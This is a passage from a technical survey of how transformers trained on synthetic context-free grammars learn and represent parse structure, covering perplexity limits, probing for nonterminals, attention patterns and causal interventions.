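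The comparison also covers Canon layers, a small addition that mixes each token's vector with those of its close neighbors, using four learned weights. Canon layers improved the linear models on the grammar task by varying amounts. Even when every architecture had them, transformers remained better at tasks that involve structure. The proposed explanation is that the linear models have ample room in their summaries but make small errors each time they compress or retrieve information, and these errors accumulate. That would especially hurt parsing, since a parser has to recover the results of phrases that ended long ago.

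The new experiments also make it less clear how position encodings rank. Among transformers with Canon layers, those without position encoding often match or beat those with rotary encoding across the synthetic tasks. According to a summary in Part 4.2 of the series, applying rotary encoding to only a quarter of each vector works better than applying it to all or none. Relative encodings may therefore have done better in the 2023 results partly because they made neighboring tokens easy to find, which the much simpler Canon layers can also do.

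### Errors in the training text

Matching the training distribution well can conflict with producing grammatical text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with corrupted prefixes, in which each token had a 15% chance of being replaced by a random terminal. With three terminals, a third of the replacements change nothing, so about 10% of the tokens were wrong. The model had to supply an ending that would have been grammatical after the original prefix.

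Models trained on clean text managed this only about 30% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then corrupted some of the training strings in one of three ways:

- replacing 15% of the tokens at random, which raised accuracy to about 79%
- replacing 10% of the lowest-level nonterminals at random before generating the tokens, which raised it to about 82%
- changing 5% of those nonterminals according to a fixed substitution, which raised it to about 60%

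Corrupting a tenth of the training strings worked about as well as corrupting all of them.

The improvement depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, the model samples from its learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable token. The high accuracies come from low temperatures. At temperature 1, a model trained on partly corrupted text always made further mistakes after a corrupted prefix, but mostly continued correctly after a correct one. With no prefix, it produced corrupted strings at close to the rate at which they occurred in its training data.

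Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch". This is how an accurate model of the training text should behave, because the text mixes clean and corrupted strings. An error in the prefix shows that the string is corrupted, so the model should predict more errors. Such a model does well when measured by KL divergence from its training text but fails when measured against the original grammar. At low temperature it recovers because the correct token is usually still the most probable at each step.

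### The best possible perplexity

Models trained on natural text are usually evaluated by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each correct token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity achievable on English, but the limit can be computed for a PCFG. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) did so in *Transparency at the Source* for a grammar close to the scale of English.

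The grammar, derived from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books, has 2.5 million rules and 54,497 distinct tokens. The method for deriving it splits symbols such as "noun phrase" into many specialized versions, which restores some of the dependencies that a plain PCFG misses, such as the preference for pronouns as subjects. Models of about 10 to 16 million parameters were then trained on 7.5 million sentences generated from the grammar.

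For a causal model, the limit follows from the exact next-token probabilities. A masked model needs a different calculation, for which Jumelet and Zuidema found an efficient formula. In the notation used earlier, the probability that the hidden token at position i is w is

P(xᵢ = w | all other tokens) = Σ P(A → w) · β(A, i, i) / Σ β(B, i, i), with the sums over all nonterminals A and B

The outside probability β(A, i, i) depends only on the tokens around position i, so it can be calculated with token i hidden. Dividing it by its sum over all A gives the probability that A is the hidden token's parent, and P(A → w) is the probability that A then produces w.

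The lower limits on masked and causal perplexity can be far apart. In the layered toy grammar, the other tokens determine any single hidden token, so the best masked perplexity is exactly 1. A causal model has to predict 2 bits of information over an average of 5.5 predictions, including the end of the string, so its perplexity cannot fall below 2^(2/5.5), or about 1.29. Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar shows the same difference on a larger scale.

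| Model | Training task | Perplexity | Limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Causal | 192.8 | 183.1 | 5% |
| OPT | Causal | 194.2 | 183.1 | 6% |
| DeBERTa | Masked | 71.1 | 63.9 | 11% |
| RoBERTa | Masked | 71.8 | 63.9 | 12% |
| BERT | Masked | 71.9 | 63.9 | 13% |

The causal models came closer to their limit than the masked models did, even though their task was harder. They also needed more text, and kept improving up to the full 7.5 million sentences, while the masked models stopped improving at around 500,000.

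The logarithm of the ratio between a model's perplexity and the lowest achievable perplexity estimates the KL divergence per token. For GPT-2 this is about 0.05, more than a hundred times the value for the relative model on cfg3f. The two experiments use very different vocabularies and training sets, so this gap is weak evidence about which grammar is harder. But GPT-2's result shows that a model can be within 5% of the best perplexity and still have a sizable error in its probabilities.

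The causal limit is approximate. Jumelet and Zuidema calculated it from only 1,100 token probabilities because the calculation was so slow. They also kept only sentences of 6 to 25 tokens, but their formulas don't account for this, so a model could gain a slight advantage relative to the limit by learning the length cutoffs. The generated text also still differs considerably from English. The same architectures reached much lower perplexities on the original sentences (115.0 for GPT-2 and 41.1 for DeBERTa), even with less training text, which suggests that the grammar had lost cues that the models could use.

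### Dividing the loss among parts of the grammar

Schulz and colleagues prove that the divergence for a whole grammar is a sum of divergences for its subgrammars, where a subgrammar is a nonterminal together with all the rules needed to expand it. The separate terms can help show which rules the model has learned badly, which the total alone cannot. Training loss equals the total divergence plus the grammar's entropy, which training cannot change, so the loss can be divided in the same way.

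Suppose a grammar has the rule S → A B, where A produces "a" or "b" and B produces "c" or "d", all with probability 0.5. A model trained on it begins with "a" 80% of the time. After "a" it gives "c" and "d" equal probability, but after "b" it gives "c" a probability of 90%. The error on A is 0.32 bits. The error on B is zero after "a" and 0.74 bits after "b", which averages to 0.37 bits because the grammar produces "a" and "b" equally often. The total error is 0.69 bits, and comparing the probabilities of the four complete strings gives the same result.

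The example shows why the theorem averages over contexts. The model's predictions for B depend on what came before, so its error on B differs between contexts. One can measure the error on a subgrammar once and weight it by how often the subgrammar occurs only if the model treats that subgrammar identically in every context.

If S has several rules, a model must also learn how often each one applies, so the sum needs another term for errors in those frequencies. Schulz and colleagues' main statement of the theorem omits this term, although a related theorem in their appendix includes it.

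Recursion multiplies errors. Another of their examples has two rules:

S → x, with probability p

S → ( S and S ), with probability 1 − p

Each S leads to 2(1 − p) further S's on average, so for p above 0.5 a complete tree contains an average of 1/(2p − 1) of them. If the model makes the same error C at every S, its total divergence is C/(2p − 1), which is 1.25C at p = 0.9, 5C at p = 0.6 and 50C at p = 0.51. Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers on this language, and the models' divergence also grew steeply as p approached 0.5. Their plots also show the errors on different subgrammars falling in parallel during training, as discussed below.

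### What the averages hide

All of these measures weight an error by how often the situation occurs, so a model can be badly wrong about something rare and still score well. Suppose a rule has a probability of 0.2% and the model uses it a tenth as often as it should. This adds about 0.004 bits to the divergence each time the rule's nonterminal expands. Validity is unaffected, because a model can omit the rule entirely without generating an ungrammatical string.

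The cfg3 grammars have no rare rules, so results on them can't show how transformers handle such rules. Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the rare rules, each with a probability of at most 0.2%, from their English grammar to reduce the computation needed to check grammaticality. Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar keeps far rarer rules. Their DeBERTa model's errors differed greatly between parts of speech. Its predictions for punctuation and pronouns were close to the true probabilities almost from the start of training.

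Deeply nested strings are rare in the same way. In the nested-parentheses grammar described earlier, each further level has a probability of 0.8, so only 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.013%, of opening parentheses lie beyond the fortieth level. An error of one full bit at each of these would raise the average loss per opening parenthesis by 0.00013 bits. Schulz and colleagues trained a model to a very low average loss on this grammar, but its errors grew on more deeply nested strings.

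## Finding nonterminals in the hidden states

The measures in the previous section compare a model's output with the grammar, but they don't show how the network produces that output or whether its hidden states contain the parse. To test for the parse, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the hidden states of their cfg3 models to predict which nonterminals each token descends from and where each nonterminal ends.

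### Ancestors and boundaries

Levels are numbered from 1 at the root to 7 at the tokens. For each level from 2 to 6, one probe predicts each token's ancestor and another predicts whether the token is a boundary at that level.

The ambiguous tokens 3332323332 from the earlier discussion of cfg3f show why a description of the tree needs both labels.

| Token | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
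|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-6 ancestor | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Level-5 ancestor, read as 11 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Level-5 ancestor, read as 11 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

In the bottom row, the ancestors alone could describe a single long phrase. Only the boundary at token 6 separates the two 11s.

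Together, the two labels determine which entries of the CKY table belong to the correct parse. If tokens i and j are consecutive boundaries at some level, and token j has ancestor A at that level, then A can produce the span from i + 1 to j. Allen-Zhu and Li call these entries the "backbone" of the table, because checking them is enough to confirm that a string is grammatical. The full table also contains false candidates that arise from local ambiguity, and these probes do not test for them.

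### A linear probe over the whole string

An ordinary probe classifies a token from that token's hidden state. In a causal model, this cannot work for every ancestor, because the hidden state at a position contains no information about later tokens. Token 5 in the table above belongs to a 12 in one reading and to an 11 in the other, and the evidence for the correct reading may come later. The problem is worst at the start of a string. Three of the four root rules of cfg3f begin with the symbol 20 and the fourth begins with 21, so the first token's ancestor at level 2 could be either, and that token alone gives almost no information about which.

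Allen-Zhu and Li therefore gave the probe the hidden states at all positions. For a string of 300 tokens, that is 300 × 768 = 230,400 numbers. Learning a separate weight for each of these, for every label of every token, would take far too much data, so they built the linear function out of a small number of shared parts, which they call heads. With Eₖ(x) for the hidden state at position k of string x, the scores for the token at position i are

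Gᵢ(x) = Σᵣ Σₖ w(r, i, k) · fᵣ(Eₖ(x)), summed over all heads r and all positions k

w(r, i, k) = exp(P(i, r) · P(k, r)) / Σₘ exp(P(i, r) · P(m, r)), with the sum over all positions m

The calculation has three steps:

1. Each head r has a linear function fᵣ, which turns a hidden state of 768 numbers into one score per nonterminal. The head applies the same function at every position.
2. The weight w(r, i, k) sets how much the scores from position k count toward the answer for position i. It comes from two trainable vectors, P(i, r) and P(k, r), which belong to the positions themselves.
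3. The probe adds up the weighted scores from all positions and all heads, and at each level it picks the nonterminal with the highest total.

The formula resembles attention, but attention weights depend on the hidden states, whereas these weights depend only on the positions. (The denominator also varies with the length of the string, though not with its tokens.) If Fᵣ is the matrix that carries out fᵣ, the terms can be regrouped as

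Gᵢ(x) = Σₖ M(i, k) · Eₖ(x), where M(i, k) = Σᵣ w(r, i, k) · Fᵣ

After training, M(i, k) is a fixed matrix for each pair of positions, so the scores are weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden states. This limits what the probe can compute on its own. A probe with true attention could search each string for the end of the phrase that contains token i and copy the answer from there. The linear probe has to combine the positions around token i in the same way for every string, even though phrases end in different places in different strings.

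Allen-Zhu and Li used 16 heads and trained the probe for 30,000 steps on newly generated strings. The accuracies hardly changed when they tried other sizes. The boundary probe has the same form, with one yes-or-no score per level.

### Accuracy on ancestors

The following table gives the probe's accuracy on cfg3f, in percent, from the last layer's hidden states. The untrained network has the relative-position model's architecture but random weights. A probe trained on it shows how much of the task can be done without the transformer learning anything.

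| Model | Level 6 (nearest the tokens) | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 (nearest the root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Relative | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Rotary | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Learned weight per distance | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Uniform averages | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Untrained | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

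The difference between the trained models and the untrained network is largest at level 4, where accuracy more than doubles.

The untrained network scores well above the roughly one third expected from random guessing among three symbols. At level 6, this is because even a random network preserves some information about which tokens are nearby, and a few tokens often determine the lowest nonterminal. At level 2, position probably helps. Three of the four root rules begin with 20, so a probe that labels the first token of every string 20 is right 75% of the time. The appropriate baseline near the root is therefore the untrained network's 68.6% accuracy, and the relative-position model reduces the error from 31.4% to 6.5%.

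Allen-Zhu and Li write that the hidden states encode the ancestors "almost perfectly". This is accurate for the easier grammars, such as cfg3b, where every trained causal model scores 100% at every level. On cfg3f it overstates the accuracy of the absolute-position model, whose probe mislabels one token in seven at level 2. These errors probably come in long runs, because all the tokens of a phrase share a label. A level-2 phrase in cfg3f has about a hundred tokens, so misidentifying one phrase can mislabel all of them.

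The absolute-position model, whose ancestors were poorly recoverable, also had by far the highest KL divergence on cfg3f. Among the other models, worse predictions do not go with less recoverable ancestors. The model with uniform averages had more than twice the divergence of the relative-position model, yet ancestors are at least as easy to recover from its hidden states at every level, so the probe does not detect whatever makes its predictions worse.

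Allen-Zhu and Li report that the probe also recovers ancestors on cfg9, whose one-symbol rules make the trees uneven. On cfg3f, it recovered ancestors near the root less well from DeBERTa, a masked model. A later section discusses this result and the order in which the information appears across layers and during training.

### Storage at the ends of phrases

The full probe shows that the ancestors can be recovered from all the hidden states together, but not which positions encode them. To locate them more precisely, Allen-Zhu and Li set all the weights w(r, i, k) to zero except where k = i. The probe then classifies each token from its own hidden state, like an ordinary linear probe whose weights may vary with position. In a looser version, the probe also receives the hidden states of the two neighboring tokens.

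They scored the restricted probe only on tokens that end a nonterminal at the level in question, because a causal model hasn't processed the whole phrase before then. They report that the probe predicts these tokens' ancestors accurately. If the network had spread the evidence for a nonterminal over the whole phrase, a probe limited to one to three positions would have failed on phrases of dozens of tokens. The network must therefore have gathered the information at the end of the phrase, though it may also have copied it elsewhere.

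Even at a boundary, the hidden state may not contain enough information to identify the nonterminal. In both readings of 3332323332, the tenth token ends a level-5 phrase, but that phrase is a 12 in one reading and an 11 in the other. If the preceding tokens don't determine which reading is right, the hidden state at token 10 can't either. The looser version of the probe has an advantage here because it can also use the hidden state at the next position, which contains information about the next token.

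This experiment also takes the boundaries as given, since the experimenter chooses the tokens on which to score the probe. A network could gather information about an 11 at token 4 without indicating whether the phrase ends there or continues to token 6. Allen-Zhu and Li recognize that the result depends on knowing the boundaries, and tested whether the same restricted probes could also predict them. They report very good accuracy, but high accuracy is easy to achieve on this label.

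### Why boundary accuracy near the root means little

The upper levels of the tree have few boundaries. The root rules of cfg3f produce two or three symbols, so a string of about 250 tokens contains an average of 2.5 boundaries at level 2. A probe that answered "no boundary" for every token would be right 99% of the time at that level. The table below compares the full boundary probe on cfg3f with this trivial strategy. The trivial strategy's values are estimates that assume each symbol expands into 2.5 symbols on average, which gives strings of about the right length.

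| | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering no (estimate) | 60 | 84 | 94 | 97 | 99 |
| Untrained network | 91.7 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Absolute | 100 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Relative | 100 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

The untrained network's 99.4% at level 2 is what one would expect from a probe that marks only the last token of each string. That token is always a boundary, so the probe would miss only the other 1.5 boundaries per string, or 0.6% of the tokens. The relative-position model's 99.8% corresponds to about one error for every two strings. This is an improvement, but it is far from near-perfect because there are only 1.5 boundaries per string left to find.

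The evidence is much better at levels 5 and 4, where the untrained network barely exceeds the trivial strategy and the trained models reach 98% to 99%. Allen-Zhu and Li point out the imbalance and adjust the color scales of their figures for it. Reporting the share of true boundaries found and the share of predicted boundaries that are real would have made the upper levels easier to judge.

### Labels that suit the probe

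Because the probe is trained on the true parses, its accuracy shows only that a linear function can separate the grammar's categories after training on many labelled examples. The network itself may not divide strings into those categories. The untrained network provides a partial control. The same probe with the same labels does much worse there, so the probe cannot by itself explain the accuracy. The trained network could still be computing something else, such as a set of likely continuations, from which the ancestors can be worked out.

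The layered design also makes the labels unusually clean, and the method requires clean labels. Transformers learned to generate strings from cfg8 and from cfg0, an eleven-level family that also has one-symbol rules, but because of global ambiguity, Allen-Zhu and Li had no unique ancestors to probe for. These experiments do not show whether the hidden states for such strings contain one parse, several, or a probability for each.

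Other layered grammars have even cleaner labels. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses a fixed-tree random hierarchy model, where a simple bottom-up pass recovers every hidden symbol with certainty. The cfg3 results are stronger evidence in one respect, because the network must infer both the symbols and the boundaries from ambiguous tokens.

Later work sometimes claims more than these probes show. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* cites them as an indication that grammatical rules are "encoded as linear directions" in the network. The probes support only the narrower claim that, after training, a linear function of the hidden states can identify the nonterminals of the parse, which are symbols rather than rules. The paper also proves that a transformer with suitable weights could represent nonterminals as linear directions,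 but this does not establish that trained networks do.

### Tokens that stand for the same terminal

One experiment avoids relying on labelled examples, though only at the bottom of the tree. It uses the versions of cfg3i described earlier, in which each terminal stands for a bag of tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li call these implicit grammars because the model receives only the tokens, not the terminals.

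After training, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They calculated the correlation between the embeddings of every pair of tokens in a 300-token vocabulary and sorted the tokens by which of the three bags contained them. Tokens that belonged to the same bags had similar embeddings. This method required no probe and used the true bags only for sorting.

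The training text encourages a model to learn this grouping. If the bags do not overlap and their tokens are equally likely, swapping two tokens from the same bag throughout the text leaves the distribution unchanged, so an accurate model can use the same vector for both. Nonterminals higher in the tree are harder to represent because no token corresponds to them and the network has to compute them for each string. Overlapping bags introduce some of the same difficulty at the lowest level. If a token belongs to two bags, its embedding can represent both terminals, but only the context determines which one the token stands for in a particular string.

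### Editing the hidden states

None of these experiments tests whether the network uses the ancestors to predict tokens, which would require an intervention. In a cfg3 model, an experimenter could edit the hidden state at the end of an 11 until the probe classified the phrase as a 12, then compare the model's next-token probabilities with the exact ones for a prefix that has a 12 in that place. The edit would have to be in a middle layer, because a change in the last layer could affect only the prediction at that position, with no later layer to carry it to other tokens.

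Allen-Zhu and Li did not edit or remove the direction of a phrase-level nonterminal in a grammar-trained transformer, and a literature search found no experiment that does. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), which analyzes GPT-2-style models trained on the varying-tree random hierarchy model, also does not study how the network encodes the relevant information. Several experiments come close, but their results conflict.

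In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three PCFGs: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions in prefix notation, and simple English sentences. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the first layer's output. These are small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features corresponded closely to the grammar. One in the English model was active only on adjectives, and one in the arithmetic model was active exactly when one more expression would complete the string.

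Menon and colleagues fixed these features at values ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive while the models generated text. Changing the adjective feature had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech. If the model had relied on this feature, the mix should have changed, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. The arithmetic model likewise produced exactly as many expressions as each unfinished string required, whatever the value of its feature.

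The English model generates grammatical sentences more than 99% of the time, so it must use information about adjectives in some form. The feature evidently corresponded to adjectives, but the second layer didn't rely on it. When the researchers changed the autoencoder's training to favor features that affect the output, they found features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that did shift the model's predictions as expected, although large shifts also made many sentences ungrammatical. The method found no such features in the bracket and arithmetic models. Like the original autoencoder, a probe could find a direction that matches a nonterminal perfectly but doesn't affect the next token.

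An experiment on brackets had the opposite result. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on strings that interleave several kinds of matched brackets. A linear probe predicted how many brackets of a given kind were still open. Singh took the main direction w of the probe's weights and removed it from each hidden state h:

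h′ = h − α(w · h)w, with α between 0 and 1

At full strength, the share of strings the model got entirely right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

This is a causal effect, but it concerns a count, not the identity of a nonterminal. (With two or more kinds of bracket, the interleaved language is not context-free.) The count is also closely tied to the output, because a closing bracket is allowed exactly when at least one bracket of that kind is open. Singh passed the edited hidden states to the output layer without rerunning the rest of the network, so the experiment shows that the output layer depends on this direction, but not whether any earlier computation does.

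There is also causal evidence about where a transformer stores relations in a tree. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used PCFGs in which the right-hand side of every rule ends in a terminal. The paper defines this terminal as the parent of the other symbols the rule produces. After each string, the model received one symbol and had to output its parent. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so the model could not find the parent by counting positions.

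Arora and colleagues changed the queried symbol in the string, which made the correct answer much less likely. They then restored the original hidden state at one position in the input to the second layer. In transformers, restoring it at the parent, the token that closes the phrase, was usually enough to make the correct answer likely again. The network had therefore already linked the two symbols at the parent, and it used that link later. This agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found at boundaries. But the parent here is a visible token, not a hidden nonterminal, and Arora and colleagues trained the models only to answer such questions, not to predict the strings.

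Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the missing test on BERT, a model of natural text, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They altered how BERT's hidden states encoded whether a word was inside a relative clause and left the rest of each state intact. The model's choice between singular and plural verbs changed in the way that English grammar requires. The same method would be a stricter test with an artificial grammar, because researchers would know the exact probabilities to expect after the edit, whereas in English they can predict only the direction of the change.

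## Attention patterns and the claim of dynamic programming

Probes can show that a network's hidden states contain parts of the parse, but not how the network arrives at them. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the method in the attention weights of their cfg3 models, since attention is the only means of moving information between positions. They concluded that the models work in a way that resembles dynamic programming. Their argument has four steps:

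1. A dynamic program for parsing needs stored results for small spans and a step that combines them into results for larger spans.
2. The hidden states at the ends of phrases contain the results for the spans in the true tree, as the probes showed.
3. Attention is unusually strong between the positions whose results such a program would have to combine.
4. The trained model therefore has both the storage and the combination step.

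### One program for parsing and another for generating

Allen-Zhu and Li state the parsing program with a function DP(i, j, a), which is true if the symbol a can produce tokens i + 1 to j. It holds the same information as the CKY table, except that i is the last token before the span. For a rule a → b c, the combination step is

DP(k, j, a) is true if DP(k, i, b) and DP(i, j, c) are both true for some i between k and j

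The "backbone" is the set of entries that belong to the true tree. According to the probes, each of these entries is stored near the end of its span, so the result for b is near position i and the results for c and a are near position j. To compute a, the network has to move information about b from i to j, which requires attention from j to i.

For example, suppose a string begins with the ten tokens 3332323332 from the discussion of cfg3f, and the correct reading is (9 7) (7 9 7), which gives 11 12 and then 13. A network running the program would store a 9 at token 2 and a 7 at token 4. At token 4, an attention head would fetch the 9 from token 2, and the rule 11 → 9 7 would give DP(0, 4, 11). In a later layer, token 10 would hold a 12 covering tokens 5 to 10. A head there would fetch the 11 from token 4, and the rule 13 → 11 12 would give DP(0, 10, 13).

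In both steps, attention links two consecutive boundaries at the same level. These boundaries are two tokens apart in the first step and six in the second. Near the root, consecutive boundaries are around a hundred tokens apart.

Generating text requires a second function, DP2(j, a), which is true if the symbol a can come next after the first j tokens. For a rule b → c a,

DP2(j, a) is true if DP(i, j, c) and DP2(i, b) are both true for some i before j

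In other words, if a b can start after token i, and a c fills the tokens from there to j, then the a that completes the b can follow. In the example, a 12 can start after token 4, because 13 → 11 12 is a rule. Tokens 5 and 6 form a 7, so the rule 12 → 7 9 7 allows a 9 after token 6, and 9 → 3 3 allows the next token to be a 3. To work this out at token 6, the network needs the information from token 4 that a 12 can start after it. Token 4 ends an 11, which is one level higher than the 7 that ends at token 6. Generation therefore also requires attention between boundaries at different levels.

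A model that matches the grammar's distribution needs the probability of each next symbol, not just whether the grammar allows it. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that computing these probabilities would need similar attention links.

### Separating boundaries from distance

For each layer and head, let A(j → i) be the attention weight that position j gives to position i. Allen-Zhu and Li first averaged A(j → i) over many strings, separately for each distance between j and i. They found that distance influences attention most, even in the model with absolute position encoding. Some heads concentrate on nearby tokens and others on more distant ones. They call this dependence on distance position-based attention.

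Distance alone could make a head appear to favor the nearest boundary, since it may favor everything nearby. They therefore subtracted the average weight for the same distance:

B(j → i) = A(j → i) − Ā(j − i)

If a head gives an average weight of 0.05 to tokens six positions back, but token 10 gives 0.08 to token 4, then B is 0.03. Three patterns remained after the subtraction:

- B is highest when token i ends a phrase, and it falls quickly for the tokens on either side.
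- B is higher when both tokens end phrases at the same level. The peak is sharper around i than around j, which Allen-Zhu and Li put down to ambiguity: it may take a few more tokens to determine whether a phrase has ended at j.
- For each pair of levels, B is highest for the nearest boundary and falls as the number of phrases in between grows.

They call this boundary-based attention. Different heads and layers specialize in different levels of the grammar. Attention between boundaries at the same level fits the dynamic program for parsing, and attention between boundaries at different levels fits the one for generation.

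Other explanations remain possible even after subtracting the average for each distance. Only one of the ten bottom-level rules of cfg3f ends in a 3, so a head that gave little weight to 3s would seem to favor boundaries. But it would not favor the nearest boundary over the one before it, so the third pattern is the best evidence of the three.

All three patterns are averages over many pairs of positions. A head that reliably attends to the right boundary would produce a positive average, but so would a head with only a slight tendency to do so, and dynamic programming requires the correct result every time. The experiment also did not remove any attention links to test whether the model's predictions depend on them.

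### Spans outside the true tree

A string of 250 tokens has 31,375 spans, of which only about 165 belong to its tree. Most of the others match no nonterminal, but many do because of local ambiguity. Tokens 2 and 3 of the example are both 3s, so DP(1, 3, 9) is true, although no complete division of the ten tokens uses that 9. At token 6, both readings given earlier are still possible, since an 11 may end there or may have ended at token 4.

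Every context-free parser faces this difficulty. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that a parser has to consider every candidate split of a span because the correct one is not known in advance. According to *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, only context from outside a span can eliminate the false candidates in a layered grammar.

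Allen-Zhu and Li argue that only the backbone is necessary. That is true for confirming that a string is grammatical once its tree is known, but a parser that still has to find the tree cannot identify which entries are in the backbone. The attention measurements, like the probes, use labels from the true tree, so they cannot show whether the network stores the false candidates or how it rejects them.

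Indirect evidence suggests that the models take more than one possible parse into account. The exact probability of the next token depends on every parse that is still possible, and the better models come close to these probabilities on cfg3f, so their hidden states must somehow reflect the competing parses. But a network could achieve this by approximately tracking a few likely parses, without the full table of a dynamic program.

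### Models with fixed attention

Allen-Zhu and Li's model with uniform averages cannot use boundary-based attention, because its attention weights never depend on the tokens. On cfg3f, however, the probe recovered the ancestors nearest the root more accurately from this model (93.2% and 93.5%) than from the model with absolute position encoding. The uniform model also had a lower KL divergence.

The hidden states can therefore encode the ancestors without boundary-based attention. The uniform model can still respond to the content of the string, because its feed-forward networks process each position between rounds of averaging. They could, for example, produce a strong signal at the ends of phrases and a weak one elsewhere, so that even a uniform average would mostly reflect phrase ends. Nobody has established whether the model does this.

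Fixed attention does not rule out dynamic programming either. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* proves that a transformer can run a bottom-up dynamic program with attention weights that depend only on position. The construction needs a separate head for every possible tree shape, and all the rules of a given symbol must have the same length. In cfg3f, symbols have rules of two different lengths, and six rounds of two-way or three-way branching allow about 10⁸⁸ tree shapes, so a model with eight heads per layer must use some other method. Still, the proof shows that a network could carry out dynamic programming without boundary-based attention, so attention patterns alone do not show whether a model uses dynamic programming.

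Attention that depends on the tokens seems to improve predictions. The fairest comparison is between the model with relative position encoding and the version of it that learns one fixed weight for each distance. Letting attention depend on the tokens roughly halves the divergence on cfg3f, though only in single runs. The uniform model is less comparable because its hidden states have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that position-based attention alone is not enough to learn these grammars fully. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they also call uniform attention "surprisingly effective" and say it motivated their later work on Canon layers.

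A separately trained model can show what is possible without boundary-based attention, but a model that developed such attention during training might still depend on it.

### Tests on bracket languages

Researchers have tested whether trained models depend on particular attention links, but with much simpler languages, such as Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets, often of several types. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open.

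In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on Dyck languages. The basic version had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. At each closing bracket, the second layer gave about 98% or more of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Probes could also recover the nesting depth from the hidden states.

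On harder versions, with up to 40 bracket types and 18 levels of nesting, blocking the link to the matching bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. Removing the directions that the probe used for depth had no effect, though further interventions suggested that information about depth and distance does help the second layer decide where to attend. Sharma and colleagues also ran the model on corrupted inputs and replaced hidden states at the closing bracket with those from a clean run. This restored the correct prediction every time when done just after the second layer's attention, but had essentially no effect when done just before it.

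The cfg3 experiments lack this kind of evidence, which in this case supports a causal role for attention. Sharma and colleagues point out that their task depends on finding a single token, which may favor one strong attention link, and that tasks which combine several pieces of information could give different results. The finding may therefore not carry over to cfg3f, since parsing it is a task of the second kind.

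Other experiments with brackets suggest more caution in interpreting attention patterns. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models with the same architecture and training data learned very different attention patterns, most of which did not resemble the expected bracket-matching procedure. Since Allen-Zhu and Li trained each of their models only once, it is unknown whether another run would produce the same boundary-based attention.

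An attention pattern can also correlate with the right behavior while hindering it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes two types of head, "violation-detecting" and "sign-matching", both more common in models that applied the hierarchical bracket rule to unfamiliar strings. When the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, accuracy fell in models with violation-detecting heads but rose in models with sign-matching heads, so the sign-matching heads had been suppressing the rule.

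### Resemblance or implementation

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models "largely mimic dynamic programming", but they do not claim to have identified a specific algorithm. They point out that a dynamic program can check split points in any order, stop early, and break three-symbol rules into pairs in different ways, so it has at least exponentially many implementations. They think finding the one a transformer uses would be nearly impossible, so they look instead for the features that all implementations share.

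A claim of dynamic programming can reasonably leave the order of operations open, but many other parsing methods share the features found in these models. A parser that follows one analysis at a time, and goes back when it fails, also stores finished phrases and joins them to their neighbors. A dynamic program differs in keeping all the competing candidates and reusing their results. The strongest reason to expect this in a cfg3 model is that the grammar is too difficult for greedy parsing. The attention patterns add evidence that the network combines phrases, but not that it does so for all the candidates.

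Some later papers leave out these qualifications. Parley and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li, together with Zhao and colleagues, as showing that transformers "approximately implement the inside algorithm". But the cfg3 probes test only for the nonterminals in the true tree, not for inside probabilities. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* refers to attention heads that "execute a bottom-up parsing strategy", but acknowledges as a limitation that nobody has analyzed the trained circuits in detail. It suggests using ACDC and EAP, two automated methods that search for the small part of a network responsible for a behavior.

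### Interventions that would settle the question

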